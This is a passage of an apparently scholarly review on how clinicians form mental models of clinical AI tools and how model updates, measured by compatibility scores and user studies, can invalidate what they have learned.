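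Classifying a model's continued learning as research wouldn't relieve clinicians of this interpretive work either. An ethics committee can protect patients' interests, but doctors would still have to judge which outputs to trust as the model changes. They might also have to explain to patients a study of a system that is hard to describe. Sparrow and colleagues suggest a compromise that would help more. Developers could let a limited set of devices keep learning under research rules, and later update all the others with the results. Most clinicians would then use a model that stayed the same between releases, and hospitals would know when to announce a change.

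## Interviews with clinicians on how they learn a system's habits

The argument that updates add interpretive work depends on clinicians learning how a model behaves by using it, then acting on what they have learned. Interviews can help test this, because clinicians can describe what they expect from a tool and how they came to expect it. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts, mostly in Thailand, about software that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. All the radiologists had four years' experience with such software and used it daily. They read an average of about 31 chest X-rays a day and had worked in radiology for 5 to 33 years. Nine of the AI experts worked at universities and one at a company.

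### Reading the X-ray before the AI's output

Several of the radiologists described the same routine:

1. Look at the original X-ray.
2. Form a preliminary diagnosis.
3. Look at the AI's output.
4. Go back to the X-ray and compare the two.

The radiologist is more confident and moves on if the software's output matches her reading, but if it marks something unexpected, she looks at that spot again. One radiologist compared this to a spot-the-difference game.

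The last step is also how radiologists learn about the software. At 31 X-rays a day, a radiologist who follows the routine makes several thousand comparisons a year. But she compares the software with her own reading, not with a confirmed diagnosis, so she mostly learns where it disagrees with her.

With use, the radiologists learned the software's typical errors. They listed recurring false alarms, such as nipple shadows, heart monitor leads, and bone. They also distrusted the software on tuberculosis, which usually can't be judged without the patient's history. A radiologist with seven years' experience said that she and her colleagues recheck the findings the software often gets wrong and may look for more details. Radiologists moved faster through the kinds of cases where the software had been reliable.

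Some of this knowledge comes from radiology itself. One man with five years in the field said his training let him guess where false positives were likely. Anyone who knows chest anatomy knows that a nipple can look like a nodule. But he can learn how often this program makes that mistake only by using it, and unlike the anatomy, that rate can change with an update.

The participants thought less experienced readers relied on the software more readily, while senior radiologists used it mainly for confirmation. One radiologist said some doctors accept a wrong output because they are afraid to argue with it. These remarks are partly about colleagues, and people may notice over-reliance more easily in others than in themselves.

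### What developers would disclose and what radiologists want

Both groups wanted the software to show a heatmap (a coloured overlay marking the suspicious area) and a confidence level for each finding. Their other priorities differed. The radiologists wanted to know how the software calculates its confidence, how sensitive and specific it is, and which findings it handles well or badly. They also wanted it to put urgent findings first. One suggested hiding ambiguous outputs or labelling them as uncertain.

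The AI experts agreed with much of this but added details about the training data, the model's origins and its blind spots. Some also proposed written explanations resembling short radiology reports, whereas radiologists complained about cluttered screens. A list of the diseases in the training data may help to explain an error, but a radiologist can't use it to decide which of today's X-rays to check twice. The study compares what the two groups think software should disclose, not what actual products disclose, so the gap in practice could be wider or narrower.

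Confidence scores are easy to misread. One AI expert warned that high confidence in a finding doesn't guarantee that the heatmap is in the right place. In the Netherlands, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (2026). The clinicians mainly wanted to know how to act on an output and how much weight to give it, while the experts emphasised performance measures. One expert said that doctors know a higher area under the curve is better, but that most of them probably assume the figure applies equally to every patient. A doctor who assumes this will think that a higher overall figure after an update means the model has improved for all patients.

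Radiologists don't generally ask for a full technical account of a tool. For *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists at two hospitals, in Amsterdam and Zurich. All 18 raised speed or time saved as a reason to use a tool, and 17 named accuracy and reliability as a reason to trust one. Only nine mentioned transparency, and nine wanted to know which patients the training data came from. One compared the knowledge needed to MRI physics, which a radiologist should understand well enough to recognise when something has gone wrong. That is a sensible standard, but with a model that gets updates, radiologists would also need to know which version is running and how it differs from the last one.

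For *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024) surveyed Swedish breast radiologists in late 2021. Of the 47 who replied, 25 said they would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree. Högberg and colleagues suggest that a lack of information may not seem a problem until an unexpected case or a severe failure occurs. A model update is one likely source of unexpected cases.

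### How first impressions last

Chupetlovska and colleagues spoke to each radiologist once, so their study can't show how trust changes. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) followed a public hospital in Brisbane as it introduced software that flags abnormalities on chest CT scans. The study included 43 interviews: 16 before the software arrived, 9 during its eight-week rollout and 18 once it was in routine use.

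Before the rollout, one registrar (a radiologist in training) said it would be almost negligent not to look at the software's output. After the rollout, staff had to deal with large numbers of images, tables and false alarms. A consultant complained that the software had circled faeces in the bowel. Another compared it to "the registrar with clever ideas, but they're all wrong". Few staff had received any training, and some didn't know the software had gone live.

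By the last round of interviews, many clinicians had worked out their own ways of using the software. One consultant looked for nodules first and then compared the findings with the software's. Another usually wrote the report before opening the output and rarely changed it. A third used the software to spot things but returned to the ordinary scan to interpret them, because the markings hid some of the detail. Others had stopped looking at the output. These habits all depend on a view of what the software is good for, which the staff had mostly formed without help.

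Naicker and colleagues conclude that the bad start had lasting effects, and that mistrust persisted even after performance improved. If so, clinicians were still judging the software by how it used to behave. But the study's results make this hard to establish. The researchers report some technical refinement, mainly in how the software connected to other systems, but they also list accuracy, reliability and speed as unresolved problems in the final phase, so some of the remaining distrust may have been deserved.

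The study also follows a department more than it follows individuals. Only nine people gave interviews at more than one stage, and the researchers treated every interview as a separate data point. Staff turnover and rotating rosters partly explain this, and they also limited how well anyone got to know the software. When a registrar rotates out after a few months, the next one has to start learning it again. Even those who stayed had to cope with variation between machines. One registrar said that the order of the processed images differed from scanner to scanner.

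Interviews about cancer care give another example of a lasting first impression. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (2026), participants described radiologists who resisted a tool because nobody had told them about it early enough. The radiologists stayed resentful even though other institutions had accepted the same tool. Participants also wanted hospitals to keep validating tools after introducing them, but complained about the work of revalidating the same tool in city after city.

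### Learning by watching and by testing

Radiologists can compare the AI's output with the image, but clinicians who receive sepsis alerts have to learn differently because the diagnosis may become clear only later. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews from 2018 and 2019 with 20 physicians and nurses at a US community hospital. They used TREWS, a machine learning system that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from the electronic record. When the study began, TREWS had been running for 11 months in the emergency department and 6 months on the wards.

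The clinicians said they came to understand TREWS better by watching what it did in different situations and with different types of patient. They also relied on colleagues' endorsements, published evaluations and question sessions with the people who had installed it. When asked what would convince them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared, some wanted evidence from clinical trials. Others said they would need to see a case where someone dismissed the alert and the patient later turned out to have sepsis. Such a case would be memorable, but it would be weak evidence of how often the system is right.

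TREWS had replaced an older, rule-based alert that went off when certain measurements crossed set limits. All the clinicians preferred TREWS, but most couldn't say how its logic differed. Some wrongly assumed that it also just checked measurements against limits, when it combined many features of a patient's history and condition into a learned risk score. They may have carried over their picture of the old system, or simply guessed that any alert works this way. Either way, they made this mistake even though the method had changed completely and educational sessions had accompanied the change. Users have even less reason to revise their picture after a routine update to a model that keeps its name and screen.

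Later work on sepsis reports a wider range of opinions but adds little detail about how clinicians learn a system's behaviour. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (2025), a review of health professionals' views, found that some distrusted early warning systems for reasons including frequent false alerts, low perceived precision and opaque algorithms. It also cites clinicians who, like those in the TREWS interviews, saw the alerts as support for their own judgement.

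Some clinicians test a tool deliberately. The Dutch clinicians whom Mingels and colleagues studied entered different values to see how the output changed, sometimes for invented patients before they used the tool in practice. One described entering an age of 70 for an 80-year-old who seems unusually fit, to see how a more vigorous patient would respond to the treatment. This is clever but risky, because the tool then gives its answer for a typical 70-year-old with the other recorded values, who may differ from a fit 80-year-old in ways that matter for treatment.

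Mingels and colleagues call such experimenting "tinkering" and describe it as part of the invisible labour of making AI workable. A clinician's findings apply only to the version she tested, but she could repeat the test after an update. If she had saved ten invented patients with the old outputs, she could enter them again in a few minutes and see whether the outputs had changed. Ten cases would reveal a large general change but probably miss one confined to a rare condition.

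### The parts of a mental model that an update can falsify

Together, the interviews show fairly concretely what an experienced user knows. The last column of the table is inferred from how models change, since the clinicians didn't describe these updates.

| What clinicians learn | Example from the interviews | Change that would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Known false alarms | Nipple shadows and monitor leads on chest X-rays | Retraining removes these errors or adds different ones |
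| Weak findings | Tuberculosis, when the software lacks the patient's history | A new version takes the history into account |
| Findings that are safe to read quickly | Kinds of case where the software has been reliable | Retraining makes it worse on them |
| What an alert means | A TREWS alert waits for a sign of organ dysfunction | The system starts to alert earlier |
| How inputs affect outputs | Entering a lower age for a fit patient | Retraining changes how much age matters |

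The meaning of a TREWS alert can depend on a design choice that users barely notice. At this hospital, the developers had made the system hold back its alerts until there was a sign of organ dysfunction, partly because clinicians had asked for something they could verify at the bedside. A nurse who gets an alert can therefore expect to find something wrong with the patient. If a new version alerted several hours earlier, even with the same underlying risk score, she might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the alert was false.

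The meaning of a score can also change without changing how the model ranks patients. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) recommends that clinicians learn to distinguish discrimination (how well a model ranks patients by risk) from calibration (how well its predicted risks match actual risks). Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients who score 0.6 have sepsis. After an update, the model ranks everyone in the same order, but only 20 of every 100 patients who score 0.6 have it. A doctor who has learned to start antibiotics at 0.6 will now treat many more people unnecessarily, and a test that measures only ranking will show no difference.

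Clinicians will notice some outdated beliefs much sooner than others. If an update stops the software from flagging nipple shadows, a radiologist who used to dismiss several of these flags a week will soon see that they have gone. But she will see no sign on the screen if the software starts to miss small nodules behind the heart. The four-step routine offers some protection because she has already read the X-ray herself, but it protects her least on the kinds of case she has learned to read quickly. An outdated belief that a kind of case is safe is therefore the most dangerous, and the software gives her little reason to question it.

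### Whether the mental models were accurate to begin with

None of these studies tested whether clinicians were right about when their tools make mistakes. A researcher could test this by showing a radiologist 50 X-rays, asking her to predict which ones the software will misread, and comparing her predictions with confirmed diagnoses. Without such a test, researchers can't tell whether an update makes clinicians' mental models less accurate. An update could make them more accurate if the software starts to behave as clinicians already believed it did.

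The Thai radiologists' account has some indirect support. For *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* (2025), an independent consultant re-examined cases in which AI had raised a false alarm. Common causes included shadows from the nipple and breast, the shoulder blade, and blood vessels seen end-on. This matches much of the radiologists' list, so the errors they described were probably real, but it does not show how often their own software made them.

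Almost all the specific errors that radiologists described were false alarms. This may be because their software produces more false alarms than misses, or because false alarms are irritating and immediately visible, whereas a miss that the radiologist also overlooks may come to light months later or never. A mental model built from everyday use is therefore likely to be more accurate about false alarms than about misses, even before any update.

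Interviews record what people remember doing, or think they ought to do. A radiologist who says she always reads the X-ray first may look at the heatmap first at the end of a long shift, and the interviewer wouldn't see it. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong typically interviewed participants for 20 to 30 minutes and didn't show them a common example, so the radiologists may have had different programs in mind. Chupetlovska and colleagues counted who mentioned a subject, so the nine radiologists who didn't mention transparency may still care about it. The samples are small, and people who volunteer to talk about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Studies like these are good for finding out what kinds of things clinicians learn, but they can't measure how common each habit is.

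### Clinicians' accounts of an actual update

Very few published interviews include clinicians describing an update they experienced. The radiologists in Thailand had used AI for four years, probably long enough for their software to have changed, but none of those quoted mentions a new version. The participants said clinicians are the first to notice shifts in a system's behaviour, but nobody gives an example of one they had noticed. One AI expert wanted training every time new software is installed.

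The clearest account comes from *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* (Shah, Crowell and colleagues, 2025), which interviewed 22 physicians at Stanford who had tried a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The pilot ran from November 2023 to January 2024, the program was then improved, and the interviews took place in March and April. Physicians had noticed that the drafts were now more formal and repeated diagnoses less often. One said the program had got somewhat better at grouping information by problem. They welcomed the changes, although one thought the drafts were sometimes too formal and corrected this when it mattered.

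This shows that clinicians can notice an update and describe it in some detail. But this update was easy to notice because it changed the wording and layout of text that the physicians had to read anyway. They had also been in the room, so they could compare each draft with what the patient had said. A doctor looking at a risk score has nothing similar to compare it with. It isn't clear from the published quotations whether anyone had announced the upgrade, or whether physicians checked the drafts any differently afterwards.

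The same interviews show how users form habits to work around a program's faults. One physician recorded a one-line introduction before entering the room so that the program would get the patient's pronouns right. If a later version fixed the fault, the physician would find out only by being told or by leaving out the introduction and checking the pronouns. Many such workarounds probably continue after the faults are fixed, though nobody seems to have counted them.

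Researchers have also had chances to ask clinicians about diagnostic tools. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025) followed a breast-screening application while its developer updated it. The developer gave written feedback, but the radiologists had one button for agreeing with the output and another for disagreeing. Their responses give an agreement rate, but don't show whether a radiologist noticed that the application had changed or what she did about it.

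### Unannounced changes in psychologists' tools

Van Zyl (2026) writes in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* that practitioners increasingly report tools that start giving different recommendations, lose features or alter workflows without warning. According to the paper, many vendors provide no version control, update logs or other record of changes. A psychologist may have trained staff or built a clinical protocol around a tool that no longer works the same way.

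If this is right, psychologists are in the position that Hatherley describes, but don't even have a release date after which to start doubting what they know. But the paper is a commentary based on a selective reading of the literature. It contains no interviews or survey of its own, and it cites no source for its claims about practitioners' reports or missing update logs. This passage presents both claims as fact, although the method section says that extrapolations will be clearly identified.

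The paper does cite research for two related claims, that machine learning models can decay after a successful introduction and that dataset shift can make clinical models less accurate. But those studies concern healthcare models in general, and they don't show that vendors are changing psychologists' tools without telling them, since a model can decay even when its maker hasn't changed it.

The complaint is still plausible. Many of the tools the paper discusses run on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can change them for every user at once. General-purpose chatbots do change. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* (2026) put 12 clinical scenarios to several chatbots in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini's answers changed in seven scenarios, Copilot's in five and ChatGPT's in four. That comparison concerns thyroid disease, and it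 doesn't show whether users had any warning. To document what van Zyl describes, researchers would need dated outputs from the tools psychologists use, along with any notices the vendors sent at the time.

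## Experiments on what an update does to users

Experimenters can test whether an update makes users' decisions worse by changing a model partway through a task and comparing decisions before and after. Interviews with clinicians can't show this because nobody took those measurements. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) ran such an experiment with crowd workers in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, and introduced the idea that an update can be compatible or incompatible with what users have already learned. They found that updating to a more accurate model can make users' decisions worse.

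In a shorter paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), the same researchers give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a model's predictions of hospital readmission for elderly patients. An update raises the model's accuracy from 95% to 98% but adds errors for those patients.

### A game with a fallible assistant

In a game by Bansal and colleagues, a worker and an AI assistant called Marvin inspect box-like objects for defects. Marvin labels each object as defective or not, and the worker can accept the label or choose "compute", which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a right label earns $0.04, and accepting a wrong one costs $0.16. The researchers set the penalty high to imitate high-stakes work.

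The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so nobody could learn to recognise a defective object. Workers could only learn Marvin's error boundary, the line between the objects it gets right and those it gets wrong. Marvin might, for example, be wrong about every object that is both blue and square. At first it was right 80% of the time. Over 100 objects, a worker who always accepts can expect to earn nothing, because 80 gains of 4 cents cancel out 20 losses of 16 cents. A worker who always computes also earns nothing. Apart from luck, workers could make money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

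The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group, the error boundary stayed the same. Another group got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. The remaining group got an incompatible update, which made Marvin wrong about some objects it used to get right.

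Workers' scores rose after the compatible update. After the incompatible update, scores fell below what workers had earned with the old, less accurate version, then levelled off again as workers learned the new boundary.

The payments help explain why a better assistant could lower the score. Over 75 rounds, a worker who knows the old boundary perfectly computes on the 15 objects that Marvin would get wrong and accepts its label for the other 60, which earns $2.40. With the new version, perfect knowledge would earn $2.55, so the update is worth at most 15 cents over the rest of the game. If all of Marvin's new errors fall on objects whose labels the worker accepts, and the worker never adapts, about 11 of the 60 accepted labels will be wrong and the worker will earn only about 15 cents. Even if a wrong label cost just 4 cents, earnings would fall to about $1.50. But a worker who failed to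 notice a compatible update would still earn $2.40.

The result also depends on the length of the game. A worker with perfect knowledge would earn an extra fifth of a cent per round with the more accurate version, so making up for one wrong acceptance would take 80 rounds, and only 75 were left. In a longer game, workers who got the incompatible update might have gained overall. The experiment shows a temporary loss, which would matter most where people relearn slowly or another update soon follows.

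### Measuring how compatible an update is

Bansal and colleagues define compatibility for a single user and for users in general. An update is locally compatible with one user if the new version is right in every case where the old version was right and that user trusted it. It is globally compatible if the new version is right wherever the old one was, regardless of whom or what anyone trusted. Since few updates will meet that standard, they also define a compatibility score:

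compatibility score = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

In symbols, C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) ÷ Σ A(x, h₁(x)), where h₁ is the old version, h₂ is the new one, and A is 1 for a right recommendation and 0 for a wrong one. The sums run over all test cases x.

Suppose the old version is right about 800 of 1,000 patients and the new version about 850. If the new version is still right about all of the original 800, the score is 1. If all 150 of its errors are among those 800, the score is 650 ÷ 800, or 0.81. The new version is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second it makes 150 errors that the old version did not.

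The score doesn't distinguish between errors that users can learn to expect and errors that they can't. If all 150 new errors concern patients over 80, a doctor can eventually learn to be careful with that group, but if the errors have no obvious pattern, she can only trust the model a little less everywhere. The score also gives equal weight to cases where doctors relied on the old version and cases where they ignored it.

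The researchers simulated updates on three real datasets to see how compatible ordinary retraining is. They trained each old version on 200 examples and each new one on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The table gives each version's area under the curve (AUC).

| What the model predicts | Type of model | AUC, old version | AUC, new version | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
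| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Failure to repay a loan | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Failure to repay a loan | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Every update improved the AUC, but none came close to full compatibility. In the worst case, the new hospital-mortality model was wrong in 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. That figure is a poor estimate of what happens in hospitals, because the new model had 25 times as much training data as the old one. Makers updating an established product start from a much better model, so Larsen and colleagues' comparison of real mammography versions is a better guide to ordinary releases.

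The score of 0.40 is also surprisingly low for a model with an AUC of 0.77. If the old model was right about 70% of patients, for example, the new one must have been wrong about at least 42% of all patients. This may be because AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, whereas the compatibility score depends on the threshold each version uses to separate "will die" from "will survive". A model that ranks patients fairly well can still get a low compatibility score if its threshold is badly placed.

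Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, show how much a compatibility score can depend on the threshold. In one of their examples, both versions of the model rank every patient perfectly, but the score can be 0.5, 0.75 or 1 depending on the new version's threshold. They therefore propose a score based on pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who didn't. Among the pairs that the old version ranked correctly, this score is the share that the new version also ranks correctly.

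Another of their examples has 11 patients. The old version labels nine correctly, and the new version gets eight of those nine right, so the original score is 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89. The old version ranks 26 of the 30 possible pairs correctly, and the new version keeps 25 of them in the right order, so the rank-based score is 25 ÷ 26, or 0.96. The rank-based score suits a doctor who uses risk scores to decide whom to see first. But it would miss a change in calibration, as would any test of ranking alone. For example, a sepsis score of 0.6 could come to mean half the risk it used to.

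### Retraining a model to avoid new errors

Standard training takes no account of the old version. It minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get further from the truth, and it treats a new error like any other. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty that they call dissonance:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance

Dissonance equals the new version's ordinary loss on cases the old version got right, and zero on all others. The developer chooses λ, which determines how much new errors matter. If λ is 2, a mistake on a case the old version got right counts three times as much as the same mistake on a case it got wrong.

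In the simulations with logistic regression, raising λ at first made the new version more compatible with little loss of performance. Beyond a certain point, further gains in compatibility reduced performance more. The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities. This worked less well, partly because the new version copied the old one's poor calibration.

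Developers could therefore often avoid some new errors with little loss of accuracy, which makes compatible retraining a possible remedy for disruptive updates. But a high λ could also stop a model from learning to diagnose patients whom the old version missed, and those patients would be worse off so that doctors had less to relearn.

Ötles and colleagues built a penalty from their rank-based score and tested it on intensive care records, using a task modelled on Bansal's mortality simulation. Their method raised the score by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035) over standard ways of selecting an updated model, without significantly reducing AUC. The gain is small, and the test involved only models and data, so it doesn't show whether a clinician would notice the difference.

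An update can also be compatible on average and still disrupt one user's work. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises a system's accuracy on moles in general from 70% to 90%, but lowers it to 60% on facial moles. If the doctor notices, she may stop trusting the system altogether and lose its help where it has improved. If she doesn't notice, she will go on trusting it on her own patients, where it is now worse.

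Their solution is to weight the loss towards the cases a particular user sees. They tested it mainly on data from students answering questions online, treating each student as a user. The trade-off between compatibility and accuracy improved by about 20% on average and by more than 300% for one student, but got slightly worse for some others. In a hospital, this method would give each doctor a different version of the model, so the synchronic variation that worries Hatherley and Sparrow would occur within a single department.

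### Whether people notice a change

*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people can tell that a model has changed without being told. The 252 participants, recruited online, tried to identify people in photographs from the American Civil War. For each photograph, a face-recognition model searched a database and returned a ranked list of possible matches, which the participant compared with the original.

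The researchers used two Microsoft models, one from 2017 and one from 2021. The old model returned an average of 378 candidates per search, compared with 20 for the new one. In their own tests, the new model also found more of the correct matches (76% against 54%) and ranked them higher.

Each participant did eight searches, and the software chose one of the two models at random each time. The screen showed how many results each search had returned and how long it had taken. After every search but the first, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous search. They were right in 48.87% of the 1,764 comparisons, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

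Participants said the model had changed in 57.0% of comparisons where it had and 61.6% of those where it hadn't. Mohanty and colleagues describe them as better at identifying changes than at noticing when the model stayed the same, but these figures suggest that they tended to answer "changed" either way. They gave that answer slightly more often when nothing had changed, so it carried no useful information about the model.

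One likely reason is that each search usually involved a new photograph, so the results would have looked different anyway. Participants' answers depended on how accurate each model seemed to them. Differences in response time and number of results did not predict their answers, despite the gap between 20 and 378 results.

Participants did have some sense of the models' quality. Without knowing which model was which, they gave the new one an average accuracy rating of 33.6 and the old one 18.3, on a scale from −100 to 100. They also did somewhat better with the new model. When the results included a correct match, they found 62.6% of the matches with the new model and 56.1% with the old one. Their precision, the share of their chosen matches that were correct, was about 81% with both. When there was no correct match to find, they made false matches at similar rates, 27.5% with the new model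 and 25.4% with the old.

They also spent about 17 seconds less on each search with the new model. The paper's summary understates these results when it reports "no measurable improvement in performance", but the improvement was modest considering how much better the new model was.

Participants who believed that the model had changed scrolled through about two more results than before, but they didn't compare more photographs or spend more time. If clinicians are similar, suspecting a change may not be enough to make them check more carefully. But in eight searches, participants had little chance to form habits with either model, so they had little to revise.

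The second study involved people who did have such habits. Ten active users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying these photographs, kept diaries for two weeks. The site had added the 2021 model alongside the older one they already knew, and they could switch between the two. The researchers told them one model was new but not how it differed.

Each user investigated ten photographs. Users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and a combination of both for 19. Those who liked the new model often praised its short, relevant lists. Others missed the longer lists, where they sometimes made lucky finds, and one user considered the old model more accurate.

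The users also developed conflicting theories about how the models worked. One thought the new model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths, while another thought the old one used a wider range of features. One believed the new model could read words attached to the photographs. Some found the old model slower, perhaps because its lists took longer to read, although both models took the same time to return results.

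Unlike most clinicians, these users knew which model was new and could run both models on the same photograph. They still disagreed about what had changed, so announcing an update without describing it may leave clinicians just as uncertain. Ten users are too few to establish how common each reaction is.

An update can also change the explanations a model displays for its advice. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, found that these changes did not affect how readily people followed the model's recommendations, but could affect how much they trusted the model and how satisfied they were with it. A hospital that asks staff whether they still trust a tool after an update may therefore learn little about whether they are using it differently.

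### Clinicians working with a model that gets worse

The closest experiment with clinicians concerns a malfunction rather than an update. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They describe all of them as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Of the rest, 19 were resident doctors and 11 were more experienced.

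The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its recommendations themselves. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong. The trials as described gave participants no feedback on the correct answers.

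Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation first. The others had to classify the recording themselves before seeing the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Radiologists in Thailand described a similar routine, in which they read the X-ray before looking at the AI's output.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. From the second block onwards they were right more often than the AI, so they did reject some of its wrong advice, but they would have done better without it. Among those who classified each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation, the accuracy of these initial classifications stayed roughly constant, so tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to have caused the decline.

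After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported a decline.

Participants had plenty of evidence that the AI had changed. Suppose a doctor working alone is right about 80% of recordings, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She and the AI would disagree about roughly three recordings in ten in the first block and eight in ten in the last. A doctor who trusted her own judgement would find this alarming, but participants seem to have also doubted themselves. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice became less confident in their first answers, although these were no less accurate than before. Participants' average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

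Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's advice gave no overall protection. In the last block, participants who did this were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, that gap could be due to chance, but the result casts doubt on the idea that reading the X-ray first is enough to protect a radiologist from a faulty update. A radiologist with years of practice on one kind of image might do better, although experience made no difference to the results here.

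In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, each with an AI recommendation to accept or reject. After each decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct. The first four recommendations were right, the next two were wrong, and the rest were a mix of both.

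Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones. They made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 48% for the AI. They rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway. Average trust fell by only about half a point over the whole sequence, although participants were learning that roughly every second recommendation was wrong.

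This suggests that prompt feedback doesn't guarantee good decisions. But the study isn't a fair test of relearning, because the AI's errors followed no rule that participants could discover. A worker in Bansal's game who lost money on a small blue square knew what to avoid next time, whereas a nurse who learned that the AI had been wrong about one fictional patient had much less idea which later recommendation to doubt.

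Both studies exposed clinicians to an unreliable system. Trust may behave differently when a poor system improves. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* hypothesises that a bad start makes it harder for trust to develop, even as the automation becomes more reliable. That would fit the lasting mistrust that Naicker and colleagues reported in Brisbane. However, the systematic review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reports that few studies have examined how the timing of errors affects trust, and that their findings conflict.

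### How far results from lay users apply to clinicians

Neither clinician experiment reproduces the situation in Bansal's game, where the model improved overall but became worse on objects for which users had learned to trust it. Broader research on clinicians and AI doesn't fill this gap. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that most evaluations relied on short-term measures of task performance. The comparative studies typically examined clinicians with and without AI, which doesn't show how they cope when the AI changes. Only 57 studies measured trust, and only six of those measured whether trust matched the system's competence. Any estimate of how an update affects clinicians therefore has to rest partly on studies of lay users.

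Crowd workers in the game had to give up their payment to find the right answer, so they relied almost entirely on what they knew about Marvin. A clinician can also examine the patient, and a radiologist who wrongly trusts a new version on small nodules may still see the nodule herself, so an incompatible update should do less immediate harm to clinicians than the game suggests. The heart-sound experiment supports this only partly, because participants corrected some of the AI's errors but still did worse than they would have alone.

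Clinicians are also likely to have a vaguer idea of a model's error boundary than the workers in these experiments. Bansal and colleagues found that workers learned a boundary more easily when it involved few features and the assistant's errors were consistent. A clinical model's errors rarely follow a rule as simple as "blue and square". An update may therefore invalidate less of what a doctor knows about the model, but she will also find it harder to work out what has changed.

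Clinicians probably fail to notice updates too. Like the people searching for Civil War photographs, they see a different case each time and must decide whether an odd result comes from the case or from the model. Clinicians do use a system for much longer than eight searches, which Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge could make changes easier to detect. But long experience with one version helps only if the change is large enough to stand out from the ordinary variation between patients.

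The game is probably least realistic about how users recover from an update, because workers saw the result of each decision at once. The new version was wrong 15% of the time, so they would meet about 11 of its errors in the remaining 75 rounds. In an invented example, a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, 30 of which show cancer, and a new version of her model misses one in ten of the cancers that the old one would have flagged. She would come across about three such cases a year and need almost four years to see 11. She would also learn promptly only of the cancers she spotted herself.

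## How much outputs change between versions and during use

The example of the radiologist whose new version misses one in ten of the cancers the old one would have flagged is invented, but a Norwegian study measured this kind of loss in a commercial model. The new version dropped fewer than one in fifty of the old version's correct flags for cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but more than one in four for cancers found between screenings.

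### Two versions of one mammography model

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen and colleagues ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of ScreenPoint Medical's program Transpara on the same 117,709 screening examinations from central Norway. The mammograms dated from 2009 to 2018, so the researchers knew which women had turned out to have cancer. Radiologists had found 737 cancers at screening, and doctors had diagnosed another 200, called interval cancers, within two years of a screening that had not found them.

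Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, and a 10 counts as high risk in the study. Version 2.1, available to clinics since December 2024, has a different architecture and was trained on more data. It is also more accurate, with the area under the curve rising from 0.949 to 0.976 for screen-detected cancers, and from 0.908 to 0.928 with interval cancers included.

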